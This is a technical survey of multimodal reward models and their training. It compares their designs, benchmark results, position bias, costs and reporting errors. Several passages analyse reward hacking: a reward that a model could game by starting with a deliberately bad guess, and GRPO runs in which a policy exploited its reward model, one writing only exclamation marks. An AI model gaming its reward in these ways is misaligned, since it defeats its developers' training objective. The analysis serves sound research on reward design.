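Because of the multiplication, consistency increases the reward only when the verdict is right. If the three terms were added instead, a wrong but consistent verdict would receive 1.0, and the model might learn to prioritize consistency over correctness.

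Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that removing the consistency reward led to significant hallucination with every algorithm they tried. However, this reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true, so a comparison that misreads the image still earns it if the verdict matches the comparison's conclusion. The reward is also fairly small. A right verdict that contradicts the reasoning earns 1.5, three times as much as a wrong verdict that follows it, so a model whose guesses are more accurate than its reasoning can still score higher by ignoring the reasoning.

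In one published output, R1-Reward compares two responses to a question about how many members of a science club went to the zoo fewer than twice, according to a table. It first counts only the members who never went, then rereads the question and adds those who went once, giving 19. This self-correction is useful, but both responses also say 19, so R1-Reward prefers the second because it explains more steps.

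### What each part contributed

The ablation on VL-RewardBench separates the cold start from reinforcement learning and removes each of the two numerical repairs in turn.

| Version | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised cold start only | 64.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without Pre-Clip | 67.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without the advantage filter | 69.0% |
| Full R1-Reward | 71.9% |
| Full R1-Reward, majority of 15 verdicts | 76.5% |

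Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, far more than the sampling error of about 1.3 points. Most of the gain came from hallucination pairs, where accuracy rose from 72.3% to 85.7%. Each repair seems to help, but the 1.6-point difference between the two partial versions is too small to show which one matters more. Training also shortened the responses by about 15%, so longer responses don't explain the gain.

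### Majority voting

A judge that samples its reasoning can give different verdicts on the same pair. Zhang, Lu and colleagues sampled 15 outputs at a temperature of 1.0 and used the most frequent verdict. Besides the gain on VL-RewardBench, this raised accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench from 80.6% to 86.5% (ten more correct pairs out of 170) and on Multimodal RewardBench from 82.2% to 83.3%. Most of the improvement came from the first five votes.

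If every verdict had an independent 72% chance of being right, a majority vote of 15 would be right about 97% of the time. The actual figure is 76.5%, so the errors are far from independent. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, which removes random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent. On a pair that the model judges correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote of 15 is right 95% of the time, but on a pair it judges correctly 30% of the time, the vote is right only 5% of the time.

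Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that at least one of the 15 verdicts was right close to 100% of the time, which they take as a sign that the model could classify all the pairs perfectly. But random guessing between two options would also be right at least once in 15 tries more than 99.99% of the time, so this measure provides almost no evidence of the model's ability.

The benefit of voting may depend on training. In *ConsistRM* (2026), a study of text-only judges, voting gave unstable gains on an untrained model and steadier but limited gains after reinforcement learning.

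Random errors in a judge's verdicts can also affect training more than its average accuracy suggests. *OSReward* (2026) tested multimodal judges of AI agents that operate computers. Small changes to the judges' input, such as showing three final screenshots instead of five, hardly affected average accuracy but reversed 5 to 7% of individual verdicts. These reversals cancel out in a benchmark score, but each one affects training separately when the verdicts are used as rewards.

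### Scoring several dimensions before the verdict

UnifiedReward-Think, also from May 2025, takes a different approach to the gap between reasoning and verdict. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had the model score each candidate on several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and combine the scores into a verdict. They argue that a correct verdict then implies sound reasoning. This is only partly convincing, because the model can generate scores to fit a verdict it has already reached.

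Training began with 5,000 reasoning examples from GPT-4o, all about generated images, which were enough to teach the model the format for the other tasks too. The model then judged a much larger set of pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues used its correct outputs as further supervised examples (rejection sampling) and kept the pairs it got wrong for GRPO. R1-Reward instead trained on pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong.

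| Version | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, macro |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| After the cold start | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1% | 69.3% |
| After GRPO (final model) | 73.8% | 72.3% |
| Final model, answering without reasoning | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO but no reasoning | 69.0% | 67.4% |

The macro figures are safer to compare than the overall figures because only the macro figures match the published subset scores. With the benchmark's original subset sizes, the final model's overall accuracy would be 71.8%. Wang, Li and colleagues say that GRPO brought the largest gain, but it added 3.0 points to macro accuracy, less than the 3.3 points from rejection sampling.

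Training without reasoning gave a much smaller improvement, which the paper presents as proof that reasoning is necessary. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the version without reasoning also skipped the rejection-sampling stage. The fifth row may be more important, because it shows that the trained model lost only about one point when it gave its verdict without reasoning first. Most of the benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come during training, and a developer who needs fast rewards could leave the reasoning out afterward. Since the model reaches most of its correct verdicts without the written reasoning, it's risky to treat that reasoning as an explanation of them.

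### Judges that look again

R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think receive all the visual information at the start, then reason entirely in text. If the relevant detail is too small to see or lies between two sampled video frames, more reasoning won't recover it. Two later judges can obtain more visual evidence before deciding.

*VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to generated videos. The reward model starts with eight frames and can request more whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Each frame takes up about 500 tokens, so the model keeps only the most recently requested frames alongside the first eight, and writes a short summary of the others. If it requests four frames at a time and keeps the last two sets, its visual input stays at about (8 + 2 × 4) × 500 = 8,000 tokens, however many requests it makes.

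VR-Thinker also makes it harder to be right by luck, because the judge must give a verdict on each of three dimensions as well as an overall one. Each verdict can be the first video, the second or a tie, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations instead of three. Half of the accuracy reward depends on the overall verdict and half on the share of dimensions judged correctly.

Another reward encourages the model to improve its provisional verdicts as it gathers evidence. It adds up the changes in accuracy between successive steps:

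gain = k × [(r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂) + … + (r_last − r_(last−1))] = k × (r_last − r₁)

All the middle terms cancel, so this reward depends only on the first and last verdicts. In principle, the model could increase it by starting with a deliberately bad guess. The accuracy reward doesn't discourage this, since it depends on the final answer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues report that their model is 82.3% accurate on GenAI-Bench and 80.5% accurate on VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties, compared with 80.4% and 79.1% for UnifiedReward-Think. But Wang, Li and colleagues had already published scores of 82.3% and 80.5% for UnifiedReward-Think on these benchmarks. The newer model therefore leads only if one uses Wang, Liu and colleagues' test of UnifiedReward-Think.

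The results on long videos are better evidence. On the longest tenth of GenAI-Bench, VR-Thinker's accuracy fell by 0.9 points and UnifiedReward-Think's by 4.0. VR-Thinker's accuracy also dropped clearly when it received random frames instead of the ones it requested, so its choice of frames helps.

*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a judge of ordinary MLLM responses a wider set of tools. The judge can crop and enlarge part of an image, retrieve pages from a long document, and run 19 checks on whether a response follows instructions such as word limits. In one example, two responses give different zip codes for the address where consumers should send a complaint form. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the wrong response, while ARM-Thinker searched the document, found the mailing address on page 5 and picked the right one.

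ARM-Thinker uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its backbone. After supervised training on examples of tool use, Ding and colleagues applied GRPO in two stages. The first rewarded any reasonable attempt to use a tool. The second mainly rewarded correct verdicts, with a bonus if a tool call had succeeded. When they rewarded only accuracy and format, the model made about 0.7 calls per pair and reached 77.5% accuracy. Adding a constant bonus for using tools increased calls to 1.15 per pair but raised accuracy to only 78.5%. The two-stage reward gave the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls per pair.

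They also built a benchmark, ARMBench-VL, from 1,499 questions on fine visual detail, long documents and instruction following. The ablation separates the effect of training from that of the tools:

| Model | ARMBench-VL without tools | ARMBench-VL with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1% | 44.3% |
| ARM-Thinker | 59.2% | 64.6% |

Of the 18.5 points ARM-Thinker gained over its backbone, 13.1 came from training and 5.4 from the tools. Without training, the tools made the backbone slightly worse. The benchmark somewhat favours ARM-Thinker, which was trained on the same three kinds of task. On VL-RewardBench, ARM-Thinker scored 67.8%, against 50.1% for its backbone and 71.9% for R1-Reward, which has no tools. ARM-Thinker appeared at the CVPR conference in June 2026, and VR-Thinker at ICML the same year.

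## Should responses be judged one at a time or side by side, and what does each cost?

Naive and critic-based models score each response alone (pointwise scoring), while generative models such as R1-Reward usually receive two responses and pick one (pairwise scoring). Comparisons of the three designs therefore usually change both the model design and the scoring method. If the generative model does better, the cause could be its reasoning or the fact that it sees both responses together.

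Zhang, Lu and colleagues believe R1-Reward outperformed two other designs after its supervised stage mainly because it compares two responses directly. They trained all three designs on the same 200,000 pairs with the same backbone. On VL-RewardBench, the naive model scored 56.4%, the critic-based model 60.8%, and R1-Reward 64.8% after its supervised stage alone. But they didn't test their explanation, which they could have done, for example, by training the same model to reason about one response at a time.

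### The cost of scoring eight responses

GRPO needs a reward for every response in a group. When Zhang and colleagues used BaseReward and R1-Reward in reinforcement learning, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt. A naive model scores these in eight forward passes. A critic-based model would also generate a critique of each response before scoring it. For R1-Reward, they formed all 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs, and the model had to generate reasoning for each one.

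The table shows the resulting token counts, assuming illustrative lengths of 1,000 tokens for the image and prompt together, 200 for each response, 200 for each critique and 400 for each written comparison.

| Method | Judgments | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, one response at a time | 8 | 9,600 | 0 |
| Critic-based | 8 | 9,600 | 1,600 |
| Pairwise, verdict in one token | 56 | 78,400 | 56 |
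| Pairwise, with reasoning | 56 | 78,400 | 22,400 |

Writing is slower than reading because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time. For 256 prompts, the pairwise judge with reasoning would write 5.7 million tokens. The gap also widens with group size, since scoring 16 responses takes 16 passes with a naive model but 240 comparisons if every pair is judged in both orders. Zhang and colleagues say that a substantial part of training time with R1-Reward was spent waiting for rewards, though they give no timings.

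### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs one number per response, so Zhang and colleagues add up the verdicts:

R(i) = sum of S(i, j) over all other responses j

Here S(i, j) is the preference score for response i when the judge reads i first and j second. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, each of the eight responses gets a reward between 0 and 7.

Suppose a judge compares three responses, A, B and C, in both orders. It always prefers A to B and A to C, but between B and C it picks whichever comes first. A's reward is 2, and B and C get 1 each, so the inconsistent verdicts become a tie. If the judge had compared each pair only once, with B before C, B would have received 1 and C 0, and the policy would have learned from a difference caused only by the order. Avoiding this is the benefit of making 56 comparisons for eight responses instead of 28. However, a judge that always picked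 the first response would give all eight a reward of 7, and GRPO would learn nothing from the prompt.

Some side-by-side schemes save computation by skipping comparisons. A knockout tournament among eight responses takes seven matches, which is enough for best-of-N selection but leaves most of the ranking unknown. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a study of long text answers, used 21 judge calls per prompt instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair once. Training time fell from 88.6 to 67.8 hours, and the policy scored 6.0 points higher than with all the pairs. A judge can also compare every response with a single reference, as in GRAM, but if it gives only a win or a loss, all the responses that beat the reference get the same reward.

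A judge could also read all the responses together and choose the best. Yang and colleagues tested this with four responses and compared it with judging each of the six possible pairs and counting wins. On their image benchmark, GPT-5 did about as well with one judgment (87.5%) as with six (87.1%), but R1-Reward fell from 58.8% with six to 40.0% with one, because its training on pairs did not prepare it to choose among four.

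### Sensitivity to order

Swapping the order of two responses often changes which one wins, though it never should. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge pairs from two multimodal benchmarks in both orders.

| | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench (1,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one random order | 62.9% | 80.8% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 80.1% | 86.3% |
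| Right in both orders | 52.9% | 74.7% |

On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4.1 was right in both orders on 52.9% of the pairs and wrong in both on 27.2%. On the other 19.9%, its verdict changed with the order, so it was right in only one of the two. A test that uses a single order therefore counts about half of these pairs as errors. Those errors are roughly a quarter of the test's total, so order matters for this judge, but most of its mistakes have other causes.

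On this benchmark, prompting the judge to reason step by step raised the share of consistent verdicts only from 80.1% to 80.8%, and a majority vote over five judgments in the same order raised it only to 81.0%. Jwa and colleagues raised the share to 94.0% by having the judge revise its own instructions whenever its two verdicts disagreed, at 3.9 times the original cost.

Other judges vary widely:

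- *AesRM* (2026) describes a reward model for the aesthetics of generated videos. Its preference changed on fewer than 20% of pairs after a swap, and on about 10% in GenAI-Bench.
- *VisionQ* (2026) tested judges that pick the best of several computer-vision outputs shown in one composite picture. When the outputs moved by one position, an untrained judge stayed with its chosen output on only 37% of questions, and a trained one on 58%.
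- *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) found position bias in every audio judge tested. The most biased was 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer came second.
- Text-only judges can be worse. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 75.8% on one benchmark with one ordering and 29.6% with another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs, depending on the model.

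These figures are not all comparable because the studies measure different things. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a multilingual test of multimodal judges, defines position bias as the difference in overall accuracy between the original and reversed orders. If the right answer comes first in half of the original pairs, a judge that always picks the first response scores 50% in both orders and appears to have no bias. Counting how often the judge prefers a different response after the order is reversed would reveal the bias.

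Zhang and colleagues describe R1-Reward as highly sensitive to the order of the responses but give no figure. Its balanced training data discourage a general preference for one position, but the model may still change its verdict on a particular pair when the responses are swapped. A model that scores each response separately can't be affected by their order.

### Cycles and the missing scale

Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Summing the wins then gives all three the same reward, so GRPO gets no signal from them. People's combined judgments contain cycles too. Yang and colleagues collected about 94,000 human comparisons of answers about videos and combined them into a graph of 57,998 preferences. Their algorithm had to delete 22% of these preferences to remove every cycle.

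Side-by-side verdicts also have no absolute scale. The best of eight terrible responses gets the same reward of 7 as the best of eight excellent ones, so a single cut-off can't be used to filter a dataset. Bradley-Terry scores aren't reliably comparable across prompts either, which reduces the naive model's advantage here.

The loss of margins is a bigger problem for GRPO. Suppose a naive model scores three responses 2.0, 1.9 and −3.0. Their advantages are 0.73, 0.69 and −1.41, so training reinforces both good responses. If a pairwise judge ranks them in the same order, they get 2, 1 and 0 wins, and their advantages become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The second response is then not reinforced, even though it is almost as good as the first. R1-Reward's ban on ties makes this more likely.

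### Scoring all the responses in one pass

*You Only Judge Once*, published in April 2026, separates comparison from reasoning. Yang and colleagues built a naive reward model that writes nothing but processes all the candidate responses together:

1. They join the image, the prompt and all N responses into one sequence, with a special separator token between responses.
2. The backbone processes the sequence once.
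3. A two-layer SiLU head turns the hidden state at the last token of each response into a score.

The loss treats the scores as a contest with N entrants:

loss = −log (e^r(best) / sum of e^r over all N responses)

If the best response scores 2.0 and the others 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, its predicted probability of winning is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

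The backbone processes text from left to right, so a response's score can depend on the responses before it but not on those after it. Joint scoring can therefore bring back order effects. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to counter this, but don't report how much the scores change with the order.

They compared joint scoring with ordinary one-at-a-time scoring on two backbones, using about 73,000 training examples. Two of the six benchmarks, MR²Bench-Image (240 prompts) and MR²Bench-Video (495 prompts), are their own. On both, the model must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing scores 25%.

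| Benchmark | Molmo2-4B, joint | Molmo2-4B, separate | Qwen3-VL-4B, joint | Qwen3-VL-4B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (macro) | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| VideoRewardBench (macro) | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
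| Average | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

Joint scoring gained 10.8 points over separate scoring on Molmo2-4B but only 2.1 on Qwen3-VL-4B, where it did worse on all three benchmarks of image pairs. Molmo2-4B may have gained more partly because its baseline was poor. With separate scoring, it got 64.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, while Qwen3-VL-4B got 88.8% with the same method and data.

The gains on the two four-response benchmarks are more consistent, at 7 to 11 points on both backbones. But the loss changed as well as the scoring method. About a third of the examples in the full training set have more than two responses, and the new loss trains the model to find the best of the whole group, which is what these benchmarks measure. Yang and colleagues could have isolated the effect of joint scoring by using the same loss on scores computed separately.

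With all 436,000 training examples, the Molmo2-4B model averaged 71.2%, against 66.5% for R1-Reward and 69.5% for GPT-5. It led R1-Reward by 10.8 points on VL-RewardBench, which shares several sources with its training data, but by 3.7 points on MR²Bench-Image (nine of 240 prompts) and 5.8 on MR²Bench-Video. So a 4-billion-parameter model that writes no reasoning can match or beat a 7-billion-parameter model that does, although the smaller model had about twice as much training data.

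### Where the speedup comes from

Suppose a prompt and its image or video take up P tokens, and each of N responses takes up L tokens. Scoring the responses separately requires processing N × (P + L) tokens, while scoring them together requires P + N × L. For a video with P = 12,000, L = 100 and N = 4, that is 48,400 tokens versus 12,400, a ratio of 3.9. Yang and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 3.9 times for four responses about a video. For images, which take up fewer tokens, the speedup was about 2.0 times.

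A developer could also get this saving while scoring each response separately. The hidden states of the image and prompt don't depend on the response that follows, so they can be computed once and reused. The speedup is therefore a weaker argument for joint scoring than any gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested accuracy with at most four responses, so it is unclear how well the method would work with eight.

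### Results in reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues then used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four responses to each. With joint scoring, the policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 92.4 to 97.0 and its MMHal-Bench score from 3.98 to 4.25. The best run with separate scoring reached 55.8%, 91.6 and 4.17 on the same three tests.

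They made four attempts with separate scoring. Some of these trained only small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the language model's weights.

| Reward model | Trained weights | Learning rate | Drift penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All | 0.00001 | 0.05 | WildVision 60.2% |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | WildVision 55.8% |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Policy wrote only exclamation marks |
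| Separate | All | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
| Separate | All | 0.000001 | 0.5 | WildVision 53.4% |

Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that separate scores make GRPO unstable while joint scores provide a more informative, comparative signal, because none of the separate runs used the same settings as the joint run. Both runs that ended in reward hacking had a drift penalty less than half as strong as the joint run's, which makes reward hacking easier. GRPO also compares responses even when they are scored separately, by subtracting the group's mean reward. A simpler explanation is that the separate reward model was less accurate, as it was in the benchmark comparison on this backbone. Separate scoring doesn't always fail, since BaseReward scores each response alone and still improved its policy on most benchmarks.

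### Comparison or reasoning?

The scores in the R1-Reward paper give a rough breakdown of the model's 15.5-point lead over the naive model. Adding critiques raised the score by 4.4 points, moving from separate critiques to reasoning about both responses raised it by 4.0, and reinforcement learning raised it by 7.1. Only the second step introduced comparison, and it also changed the form of the training text. The total is also doubtful, because the R1-Reward paper gives the naive model 56.4%, while naive models in the BaseReward paper scored 69 to 77% on the same benchmark with what appear to be the same 200,000 pairs.

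*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test, using text-only models. It trains a generative reward model to critique a single response and then score it, using only preference pairs as training data. For each pair, the model writes four scored critiques of each response. A critique of the chosen response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and a critique of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the chosen response's average. Training therefore relies on comparison, but the finished model judges each response alone.

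They trained three designs on Qwen3-32B with the same 21,000 pairs:

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, one response at a time | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Reasoning, one response at a time | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Reasoning, two responses together | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

Reasoning and the reinforcement learning used to train it together added 5.5 points. Judging responses side by side added 0.6 points on average across two benchmarks, with a gain of 4.7 on one and a loss of 3.5 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so that loss may be due to chance.

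For multimodal models, side-by-side comparison probably accounts for a few points of generative reward models' advantage on ordinary pairs, and perhaps more when the task is to find the best of several responses. Reasoning and reinforcement learning seem to account for more of the advantage, but the multimodal evidence for this is weak. Comparison may also matter more for images than for text, because when two descriptions differ in one detail, the judge can check that detail against the image.

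The text results also suggest that a developer can keep the reasoning without making so many pairwise comparisons. In reinforcement learning with groups of eight, Song and colleagues needed eight judgments per prompt, while RRM, a pairwise judge that compares each response with four others, needed 32. Computing rewards took 210 seconds per training step with their model and 560 with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. Their model took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours when they used it to train a policy, though the naive model was still the fastest.

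## Which design wins when data and backbone are the same?

The best design depends on the benchmark. In the BaseReward paper's comparison, the naive model did best on VL-RewardBench, and a generative model that reasons and was trained with reinforcement learning did best on Multimodal RewardBench. The critic-based model did not come first on either.

Four studies have trained more than one design, but they aren't four independent tests. The R1-Reward and BaseReward papers share a lead author, a backbone, a training set and some of their results. MSRL compares naive and generative models on another backbone. Omni-Reward also trains both kinds, but its models differ in backbone and amount of data as well as design.

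### Six models, one training set

Zhang and colleagues started every design from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used the preference pairs collected for R1-Reward. About 106,000 of these pairs come from MM-RLHF and 100,000 from RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and WildVision. The generative design appears in four versions. Two give a single-token verdict, as Seed1.5-VL does, and one of these is used without any training. The other two are R1-Reward before and after reinforcement learning.

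All the trained models learned from the same labels, but GPT-4o also wrote critiques for the critic-based model and reasoning for R1-Reward. The naive and single-token models learned from the labels alone, so the fairest comparison is between those two.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with unweighted means. The paper swaps R1-Reward's general and reasoning scores on VL-RewardBench, and the table corrects this.

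| | Naive | Critic-based | Single token, untrained | Single token, trained | Reasoning, supervised only | Reasoning, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 65.1 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 77.5 |
| General preference | 62.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 64.7 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| Knowledge | 69.5 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics | 78.5 | 63.4 | 65.9 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 83.1 |
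| Coding | 49.3 | 52.3 | 59.6 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Safety (bias) | 42.9 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Visual question answering | 84.3 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| **Multimodal RewardBench, mean** | 64.5 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 72.5 | 82.2 |
| General | 79.8 | 65.3 | 44.2 | 77.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| Hallucination | 78.4 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 85.7 |
| Reasoning | 68.6 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
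| **VL-RewardBench, macro** | 75.6 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 71.4 |

Zhang and colleagues also average the two benchmark means. R1-Reward scores highest at 76.8, followed by the trained single-token model (71.2), the naive model (70.0), the supervised reasoning model (68.3), the critic-based model (printed as 60.4) and the untrained model (58.7). The critic-based model's two means, 63.9 and 62.8, average to about 63.4 rather than 60.4, but it ranks fifth with either figure.

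The naive model and the trained single-token model score similarly. The naive model is 2.5 points ahead on VL-RewardBench and 4.8 points behind on Multimodal RewardBench. It trails by 32.4 points on safety, one of Multimodal RewardBench's seven categories, which accounts for 4.6 points of that gap. Over the five categories other than safety and coding, the naive model averages 71.9% and the single-token model 70.8%.

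R1-Reward leads in all seven categories of Multimodal RewardBench. After reinforcement learning, it beats the naive model by 12.4 points on general correctness, 11.9 on general preference, 7.3 on hallucination and 2.2 on visual question answering. The naive model still leads only on VL-RewardBench's general questions (16.0 points) and reasoning questions (3.8). Its lead on general questions is hard to interpret because about 300 of the 484 pairs counted as general seem to be misfiled hallucination pairs. Zhang and colleagues write that long reasoning has a clear advantage in coding and safety, while the naive model is generally comparable or better on visual question answering, general questions and hallucination, but this fits R1-Reward only before reinforcement learning.

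So the comparison doesn't show that the naive design is the most accurate. Zhang and colleagues chose it for BaseReward because it is simple and takes little compute to run during reinforcement learning, and because they expected more data to remove its weaknesses.

The two benchmarks may disagree because of where their pairs come from. Four of the five datasets behind VL-RewardBench's general and hallucination pairs are also in the training set, and the two models trained only on labels rank first and second there. Multimodal RewardBench overlaps less with the training data, and both reasoning models score higher on it than both label-only models. Training on labels alone may fit a model more closely to patterns in particular datasets, while reasoning may carry over better to unfamiliar pairs. However, the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the reasoning models also learned from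 GPT-4o's text.

### Coding and safety

Coding and safety account for about 70% of R1-Reward's lead over the naive model on Multimodal RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues think generative models do well in these categories because they draw on knowledge the MLLM already has.

The safety scores fit that explanation. Without further training, the backbone picked the right response on 77.6% of the safety pairs, while the naive model built from it did so on 42.9%. The right response in these pairs is always that the picture doesn't give enough information to answer, so a score below 50% means the naive model tended to prefer an unfounded guess about a person. Training with a reward head seems to have removed the backbone's preference for the right response.

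On coding, by contrast, the untrained model scored 59.6%, and the generative models scored slightly lower after both kinds of supervised training, at 55.5% and 57.4%. The score rose to 79.6% after reinforcement learning, although the training set contains no coding dataset. The untrained model's low score suggests that existing knowledge is not enough. Practice at reasoning towards a correct verdict seems to matter more, perhaps because a judge has to trace what a piece of code does before it can compare two versions.

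The naive model's coding score is uncertain. In a later table comparing training datasets, Zhang and colleagues list what appears to be the same model. Its three VL-RewardBench subset scores are identical to the decimal, but it gets 57.2% on coding instead of 49.3% and 38.2% on safety instead of 42.9%. The coding difference is about 46 pairs out of 582. A naive model gives the same response the same score every time, so one model shouldn't produce both results. With the higher coding score, the naive model would match the supervised reasoning model, and R1-Reward's lead over the naive model would shrink from 30 points to 22.

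The model's average on Multimodal RewardBench also appears as 64.5%, 67.9% and 61.7% in three tables. Most of the difference between the first two comes from the method of averaging:

| | Mean of the seven categories | Every pair counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of designs | 64.5 (printed) | 67.3 |
| Comparison of datasets, by category | 65.2 | 67.9 (printed) |

The two results are less than a point apart when calculated the same way. Neither method gives 61.7%, which may be a misprint. The backbone comparison lists 67.1% for what should again be the same set-up, so the best estimate is about 67%, counting every pair equally.

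### The naive baseline that gained 20 points

Zhang, Lu and colleagues had published a similar comparison in the R1-Reward paper four months earlier, with the same backbone and training pairs. There the naive model came last, with an overall accuracy of 56.4% on VL-RewardBench, behind the critic-based model (60.8%) and R1-Reward (71.9%). BaseReward's figures for R1-Reward match the earlier ones to the first decimal, both before and after reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have reused them. The critic-based score changed slightly and the naive score changed enormously:

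| VL-RewardBench, macro accuracy | R1-Reward paper, May 2025 | BaseReward paper, September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 53.8 | 75.6 | +21.8 |
| Critic-based | 60.9 | 62.8 | +1.9 |
| Reasoning, supervised only | 64.1 | 64.1 | 0 |
| Reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 71.4 | 0 |

The naive model's new subset scores imply an overall accuracy of about 76.4%, up 20 points. R1-Reward, which did not change, had led the naive design by 17.6 points on the macro average and now trails it by 4.2.

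The printed 56.4% is also impossible as an average of the naive model's subset scores, which are 56.7% on general questions, 56.0% on hallucination and 48.7% on reasoning. Reasoning questions make up at least 318 of the 1,250 pairs. Even if all the others had the highest of the three scores, overall accuracy could be no more than

(932 × 56.7 + 318 × 48.7) / 1,250 = 54.7%

The naive model's overall score could be 56.4% only if the reasoning subset contained fewer than 50 pairs. With the subset sizes that fit R1-Reward's scores, it is 54.4%. Some other rows in the same table are also off, but by less than a point. The correction slightly lowers the old baseline, which widens the gap to be explained.

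The earlier baseline's poor result can't be due to its reward head. That head already had two layers, and even the weakest of the seven heads tested for BaseReward scored 69.1%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues attributed the result to having only 200,000 training pairs, but the later model had the same number. In BaseReward's dataset experiments, 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V were enough for a macro accuracy of 73.2%.

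That leaves the training settings or a mistake in the evaluation. The gain was similar in all three subsets, at 23 points on general questions, 22 on hallucination and 20 on reasoning. The first model had also scored close to chance on all of them, which suggests that it had barely learned the task. The learning rate may be one cause. For the final BaseReward, Zhang and colleagues tried four rates and chose 0.000003. R1-Reward's supervised stage used 0.00001, and the R1-Reward paper gives no separate rate for its naive baseline. But IXC-2.5-Reward and the first stage of Skywork-VL Reward trained successfully at 0.00001, so the rate alone is not a convincing explanation.

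Zhang, Lu and colleagues credited the generated critiques for the critic-based model's advantage on hallucination, where it scored 62.3% and the naive model 56.0%. The later comparison reversed that result, with the naive model leading by 78.4% to 66.1%, so the critiques had looked useful because the earlier baseline was weak.

The critic-based model may be undertrained as well. On Multimodal RewardBench it did no better than the untrained backbone, which is strange after training on 200,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues blame GPT-4o's critiques, but the original MM-RLHF-Reward, which learned from human annotations, beat the retrained version only on Multimodal RewardBench (67.1% against 63.9%). On VL-RewardBench, the original's macro accuracy was 51.0%, almost 12 points below the retrained version's. Neither paper mentions training the scoring head on the model's own critiques, which Ankner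 and colleagues found important for text.

### MSRL: the order changes with size

In *MSRL* (CVPR 2026), a team from Northeastern University in Shenyang and ByteDance trained a naive and a generative baseline on the same multimodal preference data. This is the only matched comparison that uses InternVL3.5 backbones instead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. According to the supplement, both baselines were trained for one pass through the data with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 128. The team tried other settings without meaningful improvement, which makes a failure like the one in the R1-Reward paper less likely. The data had no written reasons, so the generative baseline learned only to name the better response.

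The purpose of the study was to test a third model, also called MSRL (multi-stage reinforcement learning). To make use of the larger supply of text pairs, the team taught the model to judge text before it judged images:

1. The model learned the format of a reasoned verdict from 40,000 text examples with written reasons. It then practised on 400,000 text preference pairs with GRPO, earning one reward for the right format and another for the right verdict. The vision encoder and projector stayed frozen.
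2. GPT-5 wrote captions for about 20,000 multimodal examples, and the model practised on these captions in place of the images and videos. It earned an extra 0.2 for correctly naming the type of task. To keep it from forgetting the first stage, the team mixed some of the earlier text pairs into each batch.
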